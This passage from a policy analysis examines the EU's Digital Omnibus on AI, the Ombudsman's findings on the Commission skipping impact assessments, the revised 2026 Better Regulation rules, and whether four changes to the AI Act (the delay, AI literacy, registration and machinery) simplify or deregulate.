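The most important omission is an estimate of the protection that people lose during the delay. In the memorandum, the European Commission said it did not expect the proposal to change the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights, but in the working document published with it, the Commission accepted that the delay could postpone the benefits for those rights. Staff called this proportionate because the alternative was to apply rules that might be unworkable or extremely expensive. They did not estimate how many people the delay would affect or how badly, and they could not draw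 on the 2021 impact assessment, which had not quantified the Act's benefits.

Spread across the EU's 450 million people, savings of €68 million to €204 million a year are 15 to 45 cents each. The lost protection would outweigh the savings if it were worth more than that per person on average. That seems a small amount to pay for protection against unfair decisions about jobs, loans and welfare benefits. However, the fair comparison is with the protection people would actually have had from August 2026, which might not have been worth much at first because the standards were missing and some countries might have had no working regulator.

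Some of the loss will also outlast the delay. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Providers can keep selling new copies of the same model. Recruitment software launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but it can now remain exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline. Developers update most AI products often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly. The Commission did not estimate how many would keep it.

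## Simplification or deregulation: the dispute and the rules revised in 2026

On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared other laws, unrelated to AI, without impact assessments. Her three inquiries concerned proposals to cut companies' duties to look for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains, to relax environmental rules for farmers, and to strengthen the law against migrant smuggling. The Commission said all of these proposals were urgent.

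### What the Ombudsman found

In the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly and needs some freedom to decide when. But she found that it had interpreted urgency so broadly that the term could cover anything its leaders wanted done soon. The Commission had justified the sustainability proposal on grounds of competitiveness, which it called a matter of "critical urgency", while its website described simplification as a "priority". In one of the two smuggling proposals, it gave no reason for skipping the impact assessment.

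The Commission also had few records of who had decided to skip the assessments, or why. For the sustainability proposal, it showed the Ombudsman an email in which a deputy secretary-general told departments, without giving a reason, to prepare a staff working document. It had no written decision for the farming and smuggling proposals. It argued that its leaders had approved later steps and must therefore have approved the shortcuts.

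Other failings differed from case to case. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal, when even the fast-track procedure allows 48. On the farming proposal, officials consulted the four main farming organisations but no environmental groups. The Commission published its evidence more than nine months after making the proposal, and seven months after Parliament and the Council had adopted the law.

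The Commission argued that its rules are not legally binding. The Ombudsman countered by citing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that an authority limits its own freedom when it publishes rules of conduct, and must give good reasons for departing from them. On this view, the Commission may skip an impact assessment but must properly explain to the public why.

Her findings on urgency do not apply to the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the Commission justified that proposal by calling it technical and published the working document on time. Two of her other criticisms apply better. She said that when the Commission relies on an old impact assessment, it should explain whether the results are still valid. For the AI proposal, the Commission reused cost estimates from 2021, although Parliament and the Council had since changed the law considerably. She also objected that most people invited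 to meetings on the sustainability proposal came from industry. At the Commission's meeting on the AI Act, companies likewise far outnumbered civil society groups.

### The Commission's new rules

In February 2026 the Commission promised the Ombudsman that it would record and explain future derogations, but it maintained that all three cases had been urgent. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a policy paper of 28 April, contains broader changes. The Commission now considers a situation urgent if the EU must act swiftly to avert significant harm, meet legal obligations or "seize a critical opportunity". To decide, it will look at factors such as:

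- a shock or crisis that has happened or that it expects
- what might happen without immediate action
- legal deadlines
- a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

How much evidence and scrutiny a proposal gets will depend on its type:

| Type of proposal | Evidence | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major new law or revision | Impact assessment focused on the main effects | Full opinion, which can be negative | Call for evidence or questionnaire |
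| Targeted change | Analysis scaled to the expected effects | Recommendations only | The same |
| Urgent, with significant effects | Impact assessment where feasible | Recommendations only | Call for evidence, in principle |
| Exceptionally urgent | Staff working document within three months | Commissioner can waive review | Commissioner can waive it |

A targeted change makes an existing law more effective or efficient without significantly altering its objectives. The Commission can cut the standard 12 weeks for questionnaires to as few as six if it also consults people in other ways.

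The commissioner responsible for Better Regulation, currently Valdis Dombrovskis, decides on waivers for exceptionally urgent proposals. The working document must then define the problem, explain the chosen approach and assess the main effects, including costs and benefits. The Commission must also report its reasons for urgency, and any derogation, in the explanatory memorandum.

The Commission began applying this approach immediately but still had to write it into the guidelines and toolbox. Campaigners were waiting for the new versions in September 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted them since.

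The European Ombudsman closed her three cases on 23 June without deciding whether the reform goes far enough. In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she called the "political context" test too vague and warned that urgent law-making could become the norm. She noted that the promise to record derogations seemed to cover only requests from departments, whereas in her cases the instruction had come from the top of the Commission. She also doubted that a call for evidence is enough, because the Commission issues it before working out its options, so people cannot comment on its preferred option.

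The three-month deadline may also be too long. In the farming case, Parliament and the Council adopted the law two months after the Commission proposed it, so even a document published on time could have come a month too late to inform them.

The Ombudsman intends to assess the reform after the Commission has revised its guidelines and applied them. Anjinho (2026) raised the matter with Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on 28 September in *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation*.

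### What the new rules would have required of the Digital Omnibus on AI

Whether the 2026 safeguards would have applied to the AI Act proposal depends on how the Commission would have classified it. The Commission could have repeated its 2025 argument that the amendments were technical and left no options to compare. The new rules still do not require an impact assessment for every proposal, and the new reporting duties apply only to urgency and derogations. The Commission could therefore have avoided most of the new safeguards without claiming urgency. For the AI Act, this possibility matters more than the definition of urgency.

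The Commission could also have called the proposal a targeted change, since the AI Act's stated objectives stayed the same. Officials would then have had to analyse the main effects, and the Board would have reviewed their analysis. The Board might have asked why officials treated companies that answered "don't know" as expecting no extra cost. But it could not have issued a negative opinion, which it did in 2020 on the draft impact assessment of the AI Act. The proposal would have had more scrutiny than it received, but less than a full impact assessment gets.

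Urgency would have been a much better argument for the delay than for the changes to AI literacy and registration. Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act in Parliament, argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission could have separated the two. She said a "quick fix" that only changed the dates could have passed in as little as a couple of months. Officials would then have had time to assess the rest properly.

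Caroli also thought that missing national authorities were a bigger obstacle than late standards, which firms do not legally need. Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, which represents testing companies, told Euronews (2025) that countries without such authorities could not officially approve the outside bodies that examine AI systems. An impact assessment could have compared delaying the rules with helping member states catch up.

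Even under an exceptional waiver, the staff working document might not have met the new rules, because it quantified only savings. The rules require an assessment of costs and benefits, which should include the protection people lose during the delay. The Commission has not said whether a few sentences on that loss would be enough. Its consultation would probably have met the rules, which require little more than the call for evidence it held.

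### Whether shortcuts will become normal

Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law who founded the campaign group The Good Lobby, thinks the Commission has turned the shortcuts it took in 2025 into a permanent system. His best argument, in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), is that the Commission itself decides whether a change is urgent or targeted. The Board reviews the evidence but cannot challenge that classification, so officials can get a lighter review by describing a major change as an improvement in efficiency.

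The organisations that complained to the Ombudsman also pointed out that Dombrovskis is responsible for both simplification and granting derogations, and that nobody else decides on a derogation when the proposal is his own.

The Ombudsman criticised the Commission's broad use of the term "urgency", but she based her finding of maladministration on several failings taken together, including the missing records and unbalanced consultation. Alemanno therefore goes too far when he writes that she found this kind of self-made urgency to be maladministration, though his argument about classification does not depend on this claim.

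The Commission says there will be more impact assessments. In June more than 60 campaign groups, trade unions and academics wrote to its president to object to the reform. The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) summarises the reply from Michael Wimmer, a senior official, who wrote that the Commission was now assessing two omnibuses it would previously have exempted, and that urgent shortcuts would remain the exception. The campaigners answered that recording a shortcut does not prevent it.

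The two sides are partly comparing the new rules with different baselines. The new rules are weaker than the 2021 guidelines because the Board no longer gives a full opinion on every impact assessment. But the Commission often ignored those guidelines in 2025, and recommendations from the Board are better than no review. Whether scrutiny improves will depend on how many proposals gain an assessment and how many lose a full opinion.

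Several groups support simpler laws but share the worry about shortcuts. One is the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Its opinion on the reform, summarised in the EESC's *Communication on a Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, is that urgent procedures must remain exceptional and that Parliament and the Council should assess their own substantial amendments, even those made in the final negotiations. The Commission agrees about amendments, saying that Parliament no longer assesses them and that the Council never has. In a debate with Dombrovskis on 23 September, the Committee also called for stronger evidence, according to its press release *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

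EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, also thinks the Commission is moving too fast. Its paper *Speed Over Substance* (Saravakos, 2026) argues that EU laws suffer more from poor quality than from quantity. It cites an index of directives (laws that member states must write into national law) from 2022 to 2024. The directives' sentences averaged 38.6 words, and only 61% of their impact assessments estimated financial or administrative costs. Saravakos fears that faster procedures will make such gaps more common, and wants the Board to have the power to make binding assessments.

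This evidence is fairly thin. His percentages are consistent with a sample of just 61 directives, and they show whether officials covered a subject, but not how well. His conclusion still makes sense for someone who wants less regulation. Officials have to put a figure on a law's cost to businesses in an impact assessment, so skipping the assessment can hide excessive costs as easily as lost protection.

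### Too much relief or too little

The Commission argues that its omnibuses let businesses meet the same objectives at a lower cost. It expects the ten packages and other simplification measures it proposed in 2025 to save businesses and public authorities at least €15 billion a year. It estimates that the Digital Omnibus on AI would account for only 2% to 3% of that. Its better argument for changing the AI Act is that requirements protect few people when firms do not know how to meet them and no authority is ready to enforce them.

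Businesses want further simplification. BusinessEurope (2026), a federation of employers' organisations, welcomed parts of the April reform but said the simplification agenda had made no tangible progress in reducing burdens. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Noerr, finds few changes in the final deal on AI and concludes that the deal does not do enough to promote innovation.

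Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the EU mostly gave itself more time. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits hospitals may be of little use to schools. The Omnibus lets a single outside body check a product under both the AI Act and the law for that product, which should avoid duplication. But this will help only if enough bodies are qualified to do both, and few currently are.

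Raposo also rejects the idea that complicated rules are good for fundamental rights, arguing that large companies can pay lawyers to interpret them while smaller ones struggle and authorities apply them inconsistently. The Good Lobby similarly argues that people affected by AI may find the system too complicated to challenge a decision. If both are right, a clearer law could help both start-ups and job applicants. Postponing a deadline gives the standards bodies time to finish work that could make the law clearer, but the delay itself does not clarify it.

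### Four changes put to the test

Simplification lowers the cost of complying with a law without reducing the protection it gives people, whereas deregulation lowers the cost by reducing that protection. The REFIT test, which asks whether a law's objectives survive, is too easy to pass, because legislators can keep the objectives while weakening the duties that serve them. Checking how each duty changed is more useful. Deregulation is sometimes justified, since some protections cost more than they are worth, but the Commission should then make that case openly.

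The delay left the high-risk duties unchanged. Its defenders can call it simplification, because the duties should be cheaper for firms to meet once the standards exist. But it is temporary deregulation for people applying for jobs or loans, who must wait up to 16 months longer for protection, even if that protection would have been patchy at first. The duties may never apply to systems launched before the new start date, which can stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

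Parliament and the Council made the AI literacy duty cheaper to comply with by no longer requiring firms to aim for a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. The original duty only required firms to do their best, so employees may not notice much difference. The change is mild deregulation, much milder than the Commission's proposal.

The change to **registration** comes closest to simplification, because providers must still register, at slightly lower cost, and authorities can still demand their full reasoning. The public, including journalists and rejected job applicants, can still see which exemption a provider claims but can no longer read its summary of the reasons. Each firm saves very little, since even abolishing registration would have saved it only about €100.

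The co-legislators moved the duty for machinery from the AI Act to machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against this for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Without records from the system, nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but these cannot replace a legal duty.

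Workers have so far lost less than Ståhl and Romani suggest when they describe the safeguards as being in limbo until 2028. The AI Act's requirements for machines were not due to apply until August 2027, and the Omnibus delayed them until August 2028 for other regulated products too. If the Commission meets its deadline, people who work with machines will wait the same extra 12 months as people who use those products. The general safety requirements of machinery law apply throughout.

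The unions have a stronger argument about what happens next. For other products, the AI Act's requirements will start automatically, but for machines the Commission must first set them out in a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. If the delegated act carries over every safeguard, manufacturers will follow one set of rules instead of two, and workers will be as well protected as before. But an investigator may be unable to find out why the forklift did not brake if the delegated act leaves out, for example, the duty to keep records.
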